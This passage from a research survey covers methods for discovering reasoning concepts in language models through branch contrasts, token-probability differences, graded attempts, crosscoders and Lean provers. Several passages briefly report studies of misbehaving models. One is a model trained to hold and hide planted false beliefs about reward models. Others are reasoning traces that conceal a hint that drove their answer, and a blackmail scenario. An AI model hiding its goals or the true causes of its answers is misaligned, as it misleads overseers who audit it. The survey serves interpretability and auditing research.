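Having GPT-5 mini rewrite the solutions did not help by itself. Nearly all of the gain came from the comparison, and most of that from choosing it well. These results are the best evidence so far that a model can learn from the difference between branches of written reasoning, and that tempting mistakes make better contrasts than arbitrary ones.

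However, the method produces training text rather than concept vectors. GPT-5 mini found the differences by reading, so they are limited to those it could already recognise and put into words. They need not correspond to anything in the activations of the model that ran the search. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) also turns failed branches into training data. On a task of finding a path through a hidden graph, its model succeeded 76.5% of the time, against 3.8% for a model trained only on successful paths. In both cases the student learns a good deal from the failed branches, but the training doesn't show which internal features matter. Liu and colleagues' pairs would be a natural starting point for finding concept vectors. A researcher could run the exploring model over both paths until just after they diverge, and fit a vector to the activations.

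### Where the parallel with chess breaks down

The point where two written solutions diverge is hard to find because their steps do not line up as chess moves do, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to find it. The model was correct 92% of the time when they split the text into steps, using line breaks, numbering and words such as "therefore", but only 64% of the time when they split it into sentences. This is some evidence against using the sentence as the unit, although a researcher who samples both branches from the same prefix already knows where they diverge.

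Even then, the branches of a reasoning trace can be reliably compared at only one point, whereas AlphaZero's lines of play could be compared at every move. Sampling more sentences on each side of the fork adds inequalities, but they all concern the same moment, and we learn little from them about how an idea develops.

Each branch has to start from a clean copy of the prefix, so the attempts a model abandons within a single trace can't serve as branches. Reasoning models often try something, give it up and start again, but the abandoned attempt stays in the text and affects everything after it, unlike a rejected line in a search tree. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested this with 11,520 continuations from traces with a failed attempt left in, cut out or replaced by a summary. The model could still succeed with the failed attempt left in, but much less often.

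A point in a trace can also have a high value only because little work remains. Bulut gave continuations a fixed number of tokens and found that many apparent breakthroughs were the points at which the rest of the solution began to fit within that limit. He compared each point with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a point with a large advantage over that fresh start where a longer fresh start, of 4,096 tokens, also fell short. He used two small models, so larger ones may behave differently. Comparing A with B at the same fork avoids part of this problem, but A may still score higher because it finishes a calculation that B postpones. Generous length limits would reduce that advantage.

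Some influences don't produce a fork. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and collected traces that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the opening sentences of these traces into prompts without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly changed many choices, including how often the model reconsidered, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. A concept that works this way could have a large effect without standing out at any single branching point.

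The example also shows that a trace can omit what caused its conclusion. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a related result for wrong answers, from experiments that transplanted internal states from reasoning traces and checked whether the model then gave the right answer. In all but six of the failed traces, a state from at least one position and layer produced the right answer. Some of these successes could be chance, since every position and layer was tried, but chance would not explain why successful states were denser in correct traces than in incorrect ones. These results favor comparing activations over reading the text. However, if the useful idea is also present in the failing branch, the subtraction may remove it.

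Finally, comparing branches requires a way to judge their outcomes. For mathematics, a program can check the final answer, but for the blackmail scenario Macar and colleagues used a language model to classify the outcomes. Even a reliable check of the answer can reward bad reasoning. In one of Liu and colleagues' problems, about the volume of a wedge cut from a cylinder, the search found a path that assumed without justification that the wedge was half of the cylinder. The path earned the full reward because its answer was correct.

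## Differences in token probabilities as the signal

Comparing branches takes many sampled continuations and some way to judge how each one ended. Token probabilities need neither. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Anyone who can run an open model can record its logits at every position in a text, without labels. Researchers compare logits between two candidate tokens in one model, between a strong and a weak model, or between the same model before and after training.

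### Two tokens in one model

The logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If token A has a logit of 6 and token B a logit of 4, the difference is 2, and A is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as B. Researchers often use such differences to measure how much a part of the network matters, for instance when choosing which attention heads to study. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a difference in log probability to score how much a feature contributes to correct behaviour. In such work the researcher already knows which token is right, but a search for unknown concepts could rely only on the model's first guess.

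There is also a geometric reason to be careful. A logit is the inner product of the network's final activation $h$ with a fixed output vector $u_v$ for that token, so

$$\ell_A-\ell_B=(u_A-u_B)\cdot h .$$

Searching the final activations for the direction that best predicts this difference will recover $u_A-u_B$, which encodes the choice between two words. Any concept behind that choice has to come from earlier layers.

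### A strong model and a weak one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a way of generating text that favours tokens a strong model rates much more highly than a weak one does. The score of a token $v$ after the text $x$ is

$$s(v)=\log p_{\text{strong}}(v\mid x)-\log p_{\text{weak}}(v\mid x),$$

and only plausible tokens compete, meaning those with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the strong model's highest probability. Suppose a jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount, and the models are about to say how to find the original price.

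| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| divide | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |

The strong model gives the highest probability to "multiply", which is wrong. With $\alpha=0.2$, the plausibility rule excludes tokens with a probability below 0.10. This removes "purple", a nonsensical choice that would otherwise have scored highest, and leaves "divide" with the highest score.

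Li and colleagues advise choosing a weak model that has the faults one wants to remove. They paired a 13-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter one from the same family. For concept discovery, the weak model should lack the ideas one wants to find, because ideas present in both models tend to cancel out in the difference. O'Brien and Lewis (2023) applied the method to reasoning in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) used a version of the score as the reward in a tree search.

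### Before and after training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because the language model it trains defines a reward of its own. The formula for this reward in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) is equivalent to

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\big]+c(x).$$

The two probabilities are the ones the trained model and a reference model (usually the same model before this training) give to answer $y$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt $x$, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, but these rewards can't be compared across prompts.

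For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log probability of a long answer from −80 to −75 and lowers that of a short answer from −48 to −52. Without the shared term, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.4. The gap of 0.9 corresponds to a 71% chance that the long answer is preferred, although the trained model is still far more likely to write the short one. The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's log probability, whatever its starting value.

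The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the reward is also a sum, with one term per token. Each term is $\beta$ times the contrastive-decoding score, with the trained model as the strong model and the reference as the weak one.

### Versions that disagree

Both of these scores resemble the chess study's search-free filter, which kept only positions where AlphaZero and a version rated 75 Elo points lower chose different moves. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also compared versions. For that paper, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik read 100 games from each of several matches between successive stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it valued material properly, and that the version at 64,000 steps improved further because it understood king safety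 better.

To find concepts this way, a researcher would run both versions of a language model over the same text and keep the tokens where their probabilities differ most. The researcher would then compare activations at those tokens, but each version has only one activation per token. One option is to add each version's most probable token to the same prefix, run one model a little further on both texts, and fit a vector to the contrast, as with branches. Another is to subtract the older version's activation from the newer one's at the same token. Subtraction makes sense if training left most directions in place, which is more likely for two versions of one model than for unrelated models. Recent studies have carried out parts of this plan.

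### The few tokens that training changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's and each trained version's probabilities at each token, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of tokens for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained version.

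To test whether the other tokens matter, Meng and colleagues let the base model write answers to AIME competition problems but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence was high. They also did the reverse. The table shows the average number of tokens the swaps changed per answer.

| Problems and version | Base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Swaps that brought the base model to about the trained level | Swaps that brought the trained model to about the base level |
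|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8% | 26% | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8% | 45% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5% | 13% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% | 32% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

The design partly explains this result. Once every high-divergence token comes from the trained model, the mixture differs from that model only where the two versions nearly agree, so its accuracy should be close to the trained model's. The small number of swaps needed is more informative, because it makes differences between the versions a good guide to where the improvement lies.

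Differences in token probabilities are a poorer guide to what the improvement is. The tokens that training left unchanged were mostly numerals and operators, while the changed ones included function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations. Meng and colleagues note that many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader, yet the swaps still changed whether the answer was right. The useful difference in activations may appear only some tokens later, as at a fork in a reasoning trace.

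### Training on the difference

*LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that these differences can track quality. It compared a strong 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a weak general model a third of its size. On school mathematics problems, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was below 0.1 at 60% of tokens and above 0.4 at 20%. Wang and colleagues kept the tokens above 0.4 and trained the strong model towards those with high contrastive scores.

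The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 54.0%, although the method involved no checking of answers. Ordinary training on the model's own correct solutions reached 50.6%. Accuracy was still 53.8% when Wang and colleagues dropped only the token selection, but fell to 44.8% when they dropped only the contrastive score. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the models. Selecting tokens added little accuracy but reduced the amount of training.

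The result depends heavily on the pair of models. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started at 63.9% on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Training it against a model 53 points weaker at school mathematics raised its score to 70.8%, but training it against one only 15 points weaker lowered it to 60.9%. Two strong, already instruction-trained models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues also point out that the divergence can be large when both models are following a wrong line of reasoning. They reduced this risk by using easy problems and only the first 128 tokens of each solution, but unfamiliar ideas are least likely to appear under those conditions.

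### Turning differences into words and features

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for what training had changed without knowing anything about the training data. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version over ordinary web text and computed, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary,

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

At any one position, this ranks tokens in the same order as the log ratio of their probabilities. Kocher and colleagues noted the tokens with the largest increases at each position (they recommend 100) and counted how often each token was among them.

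One test used a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" made the list at 12.5% of positions, and one planted belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. But "for" and "in" made it at nearly 8%, about as often as "Perl" and "poetry", which Kocher and colleagues count as hits. Someone who didn't know the planted beliefs would have trouble telling those hits from background noise.

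These differences appear even in text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found the same for activations in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where the average difference over the first few tokens of random text often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. This is useful for an audit but a nuisance for concept discovery, because averaging brings out differences that are present everywhere, and these reveal little about any particular decision. Kocher and colleagues partly addressed this by factorising the logit differences into groups of tokens whose logits rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about code comments, one group concerned baking, another concerned programming, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

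A crosscoder makes the comparison inside the networks. It is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models, and it reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of vectors. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard instrument for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. If feature $i$ has the vector $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B, its share in A is

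$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature and a value near 1 suggests one that only A has, but these suggestions can be wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder et al., 2025) reported that one type of crosscoder produced 3,176 features that appeared exclusive to the chat version of a small Gemma model, and that most were not specific to it. A different sparsity rule largely solved the problem.

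In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models from different developers by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B and features for Chinese government narratives in Qwen3 8B, and steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly. In a synthetic test with known concepts, the reserved dictionary recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives. The features they highlight concern political loyalties and refusals, which matter for safety but not for solving problems. To look for reasoning concepts, a researcher could rank a crosscoder's features by how active they are at the tokens where two versions of a model assign different probabilities.

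### Confidence, change and wording

A large difference need not mean that either option is better. The clearest example is the 52 planted beliefs, where training changed the model a great deal and every change was false. Differences also depend on how uncertain the older model was. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base models disagree more with their aligned versions where the base model is uncertain, and a model can be uncertain simply because a sentence has several good continuations.

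Much of the change is in wording. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that alignment training mainly affects discourse markers, transitions and safety disclaimers. When Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning traces, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These words may accompany a real habit of reconsidering, but the logits alone can't show whether they do.

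*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the implicit reward depends on exact words. Implicit and ordinary reward models were trained on the same pairs, in which the chosen answer agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time, far below chance. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how the implicit reward learns, since raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that could fill the same place, including those a paraphrase would use.

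The gap is smaller on realistic data. On chat preferences, the implicit models ranked 65% of new pairs correctly and the ordinary ones 75%. On mathematics and code, the same implicit models did better than the ordinary ones, by 72% to 62%, so the implicit reward can't consist only of wording. In another experiment, implicit reward models learned to recognise a route that visits every point of a graph exactly once, with 99% accuracy on new graphs, although they couldn't write a single such route. This result favours the signal because it shows that the signal can rank answers the model could not have produced.

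### Choosing where to look

Even if most of these objections are right, differences in token probabilities could still be used to select places in a text, with a checked answer or some other signal determining which continuation is better. In chess, disagreement between versions likewise only selected the positions, and the search then determined which line was better. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) similarly uses the gap in implicit reward to choose which preference pairs to train on, from pairs that people have already labelled.

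This works better for some pairs of models than for others. In a trace of 4,200 tokens, a difference like SimpleRL's would leave fewer than 85 places to examine, while one like DAPO's could leave about 700, several times the number of sentences in the trace. Judging single tokens would also take a lot of computation. In the first row of the table, 38 swaps raised accuracy by about 17 points, or less than half a point per swap on average. If the gain were spread evenly, detecting the effect of one swap would take more than 50,000 continuations per branch. Some tokens must matter more than others, but the gain probably isn't concentrated in one or two, because Meng and colleagues saw accuracy rise gradually as they allowed more swaps.

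A researcher could shorten the list by keeping only the tokens where the older model was confident and the newer one preferred a different token, which removes many free choices of phrasing. Such cases may be rare, because even where the versions differed most, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The training method in *Rebellious Student* (2026) is an exception. It promotes tokens to which the base model gave a probability below 0.001, and does so more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. At each remaining place, the researcher could let both versions write a whole sentence and judge the sentences by their outcomes, which gives the two choices room to have a measurable effect.

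## Checked answers and proofs as the signal

Token probabilities can narrow down where to look, but judging which continuation was better requires another signal. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can often provide that signal by checking the result. This is the closest equivalent language models have to the rules of chess, which determine who won regardless of anyone's opinion. A solution with the right answer counts as a success even if every reader finds it clumsy, so the signal doesn't penalize unfamiliar ideas the way human preferences do.

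Graded attempts are also plentiful, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems produces them as a by-product. One public collection that Bulut analysed holds 192,315 graded attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems. Another has 256 attempts by a smaller model at each of 128 problems, including the failed ones.

### From graded attempts to contrast pairs

A researcher samples several attempts at each problem, grades them by program, and keeps the problems that the model solved only sometimes. Every success then forms a contrast pair with every failure at the same problem, and the researcher compares the activations within each pair. With $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the number of pairs is

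$$k\,(n-k).$$

Sixteen attempts give 64 pairs of one success and one failure if eight succeed, and 15 pairs if only one succeeds. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there are no pairs.

The 64 pairs reuse the same 16 activations, so they are not independent evidence. A better guide is the standard error of the difference between the average activations for successes and failures. If activations vary equally in both groups, this error is about twice as large with one success and 15 failures as with eight of each. But the problem with only one success in 16 attempts may be more interesting, because that success may depend on an idea the model rarely has. At the same pass rate, 128 attempts would yield about eight successes to average over.

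Easy problems become less useful as models improve, because the analysis needs failures as well as successes. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will succeed in all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and a model that solves it 99% of the time will do so 85% of the time. Even with 256 attempts per problem, Bulut found enough successes and failures for his analysis in only 22 of the 128 problems. Researchers therefore have to keep finding harder problems that a program can still check. One advantage of harder problems is that they are more likely to reveal ideas that people lack.

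*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* used an even stricter selection. It took eight attempts per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model and kept only problems with exactly four successes. That left 15 of 60 problems from the AIME competition and 13 of 104 from AMC-12, an easier competition. The rule rejects many suitable problems, since a problem with a true success rate of 50% meets it only 27% of the time. But because every remaining problem has an even split, knowing which problem an attempt belongs to doesn't help predict whether it succeeded.

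### Reading success from activations

If models represent success, a probe should be able to detect it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the traces of six reasoning models into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another language model extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether the intermediate answer was correct from the last-layer activation at the end of each chunk. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on harder competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME.

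The researchers also used the classifier to stop the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the classifier was confident that an answer was right. The model wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy barely changed (88.2% instead of 88.6%). When it wasn't stopped, the model evidently kept working after its activations already indicated that its answer was probably right.

Other probes predict success before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes one such probe. Di Cicco gave a 4-billion-parameter model 444 programming tasks and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe on this activation predicted whether the model's first program would pass the tests with an AUC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to be harder, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of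 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842.

This is good evidence that the model represents something about the task, but it doesn't help build contrast pairs, because all attempts at a task share that activation and subtracting one from another gives zero. The probe can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed at that task. Di Cicco also hoped to compare failed programs with the model's own repairs, which would make excellent contrast pairs. But the model repaired only 20 of its 266 failures within four further tries, too few to estimate a direction with 2,560 components.

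### Separating the attempt from the problem

The same difficulty affects any probe that researchers test on many problems at once, because most of the comparisons behind an AUC involve two different problems. Bulut writes this as

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure comparisons that fall within one problem. Take 100 problems with 16 attempts and eight successes each. There are 6,400 comparisons within problems out of 640,000 in all, so $\lambda$ is 1%. A probe that ranked attempts at the same problem perfectly, but guessed between problems, would score 0.505.

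Bulut also tried to predict the success of each DeepSeek-R1 attempt using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. The AUC was 0.873, which is within the range reported for published probes. The probe he reconstructed had done no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same problem, so he trained another specifically for that task. Its AUC was 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning.

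*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's attempts at synthetic logic questions, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is about 5 points, so the result is well above chance. But on a second set of questions, a language model fine-tuned to judge the text of the first 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was visible in the words. The test on school mathematics was inconclusive because the model was right about 95% of the time, which left few failures to compare.

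The balanced attempts in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* also rule out difficulty as an explanation. Probes on the activations at the end of each trace had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.76, but the researchers split the traces at random rather than by problem, so a probe could have learned which final answer was right for a particular problem. The 32-billion-parameter model also generated the traces, while the activations came from models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as they processed those traces.

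To find the "reasoning-critical" neurons, the researchers scored each neuron by its average activity over successful traces minus its average over failed ones. They kept neurons whose average was positive for one group and negative for the other, then took the 50 with the largest scores, about 0.03% of all neurons. Amplifying these neurons raised the number of AIME 2024 problems solved from 11 to 14 out of 23, a difference that could be chance. Because the score averages over every problem, it favours whatever successful traces have in common.

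The ends of successful traces may share the model's judgment that its answer is correct. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on puzzles that involve making a target number from a few given ones. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped it from checking its answers. A vector fitted to the ends of successful traces might therefore represent that the answer passed the check, which doesn't explain how the model found it. Reading activations earlier in the trace, before any check, would avoid this problem.

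### Correct and incorrect programs

Code can be used to test directly whether there is one direction for correctness. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) compared activations for correct and incorrect programs written for the same task. In four models, the resulting direction picked out correct programs better than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence did.

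*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) then compared 576 configurations for extracting the direction. The best configuration for one benchmark, BigCodeBench, subtracted the average activation of incorrect programs from that of correct ones, averaging over all the tokens of each program. The table shows how often this direction picked the correct program out of four candidates on that benchmark, where guessing would give 25%.

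| Source of the pairs | Mistral | CodeLlama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 73.5% | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 36.3% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 24.6% | 18.7% | 28.4% |

Other settings sometimes transferred better, but none was best everywhere. On HumanEval, a third benchmark, reading only the last token generally worked better.

One possible reason is that the pairs differed in too many ways. Each pair matched the benchmark's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt, so the direction could have picked up differences in style, structure or variable names. To test this, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted to these cleaner pairs separated the correct programs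 from the broken ones with high accuracy but were no better at ranking ordinary candidates.

Perhaps the models represent many particular mistakes separately, with no single direction for "correct". That would be a bigger problem for a general correctness detector than for concept discovery, which looks for specific ideas. A researcher could group the pairs by type of mistake and test whether a vector from one group correctly ranks new pairs in that group.

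### Where the labels go wrong

A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, as in the cylinder wedge case that Liu and colleagues found. Multiple-choice questions make this much more common. Suppose a model works out the answer in a third of its attempts and otherwise guesses among four options. It will be right half the time, and a third of its correct answers will be guesses.

Tests for code are often too lenient. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* reports that one model had 115 programs accepted on HumanEval but 104 on a version with stricter tests. On MBPP, the number fell from 260 to 220. So about 10% and 15% of the accepted programs were probably wrong, and a contrast pair that uses one of them as its correct example may compare two wrong programs.

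Length limits cause errors in the other direction. In Kirin's experiment on school mathematics problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of the model's readable answers did with a limit of 448. Many of the "failures" under the shorter limit were attempts that the limit had cut off, so a vector fitted to those labels would partly represent whether an attempt was complete.

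Even an accurate label applies to the whole attempt, not to its individual steps. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled fresh continuations from many points in the failed traces of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a correct answer as out of reach at a given point if continuations from that point and from every later one succeeded at most 10% of the time. In the largest group of failures, the answer was out of reach from the start. In another group it stayed within reach to the end, and in the rest it was within reach until a particular step.

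A probe trained on final verdicts had an AUC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using only text features, such as how often the model backtracked, had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the traces with one fatal step as more likely right than wrong. None of the individual probes Subhnil and colleagues tested located the fatal step better than a rule that guesses a late step based on the trace's length.

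This matters for contrast pairs because the useful difference may concern one step among dozens, and averaging activations over the whole trace dilutes it with the other steps. A researcher can locate the step by sampling continuations, which takes the computation described earlier for branches, and then build the pair at that step.

### Provers that search

Formal proof removes several of these problems. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones. A program checks every step, so a finished proof cannot reach its conclusion by luck.

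Some provers look for such proofs with a tree search much like AlphaZero's. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes an early example, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent one, DeepMind's AlphaProof. Each node in AlphaProof's tree is a proof state (what has yet to be proved), and each edge is a tactic (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). A network suggests tactics, and the search chooses among them with a rule similar to AlphaZero's.

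The chess method could carry over almost unchanged to provers that search over tactics in Lean. At some proof state, a researcher would take the tactic that led to a finished proof and another that the search visited often but rated much lower. They would run the network on the states that follow each tactic and fit a vector that scores the better branch higher by a margin. These provers generate each step from the current proof state, much as AlphaZero evaluates a position, whereas the activations in a reasoning trace depend on everything written before. The search tree also contains only tactics that Lean accepted, so garbled code is never used as the lower-rated branch.

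Two details would need changing. A tactic can split a goal into several that all need proof, so a branch may not remain a single line that the researcher can compare step by step. An accepted proof is conclusive, but an abandoned branch may still be provable, so the researcher could search the rejected branch further for a proof before using a pair.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest work, *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025), adds vectors to a prover's activations to encourage an informal thought before or alongside the next tactic. Those vectors improve proof search, but they are meant to bring out a form of reasoning, not to represent what made one branch better than another.

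The method would not suit every prover. *LeanTree* (2025) distinguishes provers that work step by step with the checker from those that write a whole proof and check it only at the end. The second kind produces no tree, so the researcher still has only successes and failures. Language models can supply some of the missing information. *VERITAS* (2026) has a language model write several ways to finish a proof from the current goal, and uses a model to estimate the probability that each partial proof can be completed. *LeanProgress* (2025) predicts how many steps remain. Both give graded values instead of a bare pass or fail, but these are predictions and can be wrong.

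The concepts found this way might concern Lean more than mathematics. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but break down because of a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a lemma that doesn't exist. The search tree would exclude the invented lemmas but not valid tactics that don't advance the proof. Comparing branches that introduce different intermediate claims, rather than different commands for the same claim, should reveal more mathematical concepts.

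Lean also checks only the statement it receives, which may not match the original problem. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies models that judge whether a formal statement matches a trusted reference. A classifier on sparse features from one of these models reached an AUC of 0.960. For two others, classifiers on the features reached 0.90 and 0.88, while the models' own scores reached only about 0.76, so the activations contained information that the scores did not reflect.

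### Ideas outside the search

*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) points out that a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet, whereas chess players learn their concepts over many games. A classic example is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour. If every branch of a search only tries arrangements, comparing the branches will never reveal the idea of colouring, because a comparison can find an idea only if at least one branch contains it.

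Programs also can't check most uses of language, such as advice to a grieving friend or a judgement about a novel, so researchers would have to hope that features found in mathematics matter there too. Zhang and colleagues found mixed evidence of transfer between two checkable subjects. For the 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained on two sets of mathematics problems had AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on such puzzles. The logic probe transferred better, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on mathematics. Some general sign of success therefore seems to carry over, but a probe for correctness cannot show whether the specific ideas behind a good proof would help in giving advice.

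## Whether the contrast finds good reasoning or only its outward form

A relevance signal can rank two answers correctly and still lead a researcher to the wrong features. The better answer may contain a better idea, but it may also be longer, tidier or finished, and a method that looks for any difference will find the one that is easiest to detect. In human preference data, that was often formatting. Checking answers for correctness removes the influence of annotators' taste, but right and wrong solutions can still look very different.

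### A dictionary trained on rewarded reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tested this on traces left over from reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. After removing very short, repetitive and largely non-English text, they kept 1,000 traces with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 22. The reward determined which traces they used but was not part of the training formula.

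The researchers measured how well the features separated good traces from bad ones with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Across all 16,384 features it was 0.005, so the groups overlapped almost completely. The researchers then kept only the features that individually distinguished good traces from bad ones and projected them with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a map. The score rose to 0.79.

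That rise is partly circular, because the researchers chose features for how well they separated these traces and then measured the separation on the same traces. Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge this, and their controls are the most useful part of the study. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without reading activations, separated good traces from bad with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out traces. A classifier that used only the trace's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it contained a boxed final answer reached an AUC of 0.70.

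Good and bad traces differ clearly in these cues. The median good trace had 1,211 words and the median bad one 453. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of good traces and 69% of bad ones, so checking for a boxed answer alone would give an AUC of 0.65. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the model produced a complete solution.

Completeness clearly matters, but it may not be the whole explanation. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20. The text classifier also still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and words related to the answer's format, so something else in the text must distinguish the groups. It could be subject matter, since the paper doesn't describe matching good and bad traces by problem, and traces on easy subjects would earn more rewards.

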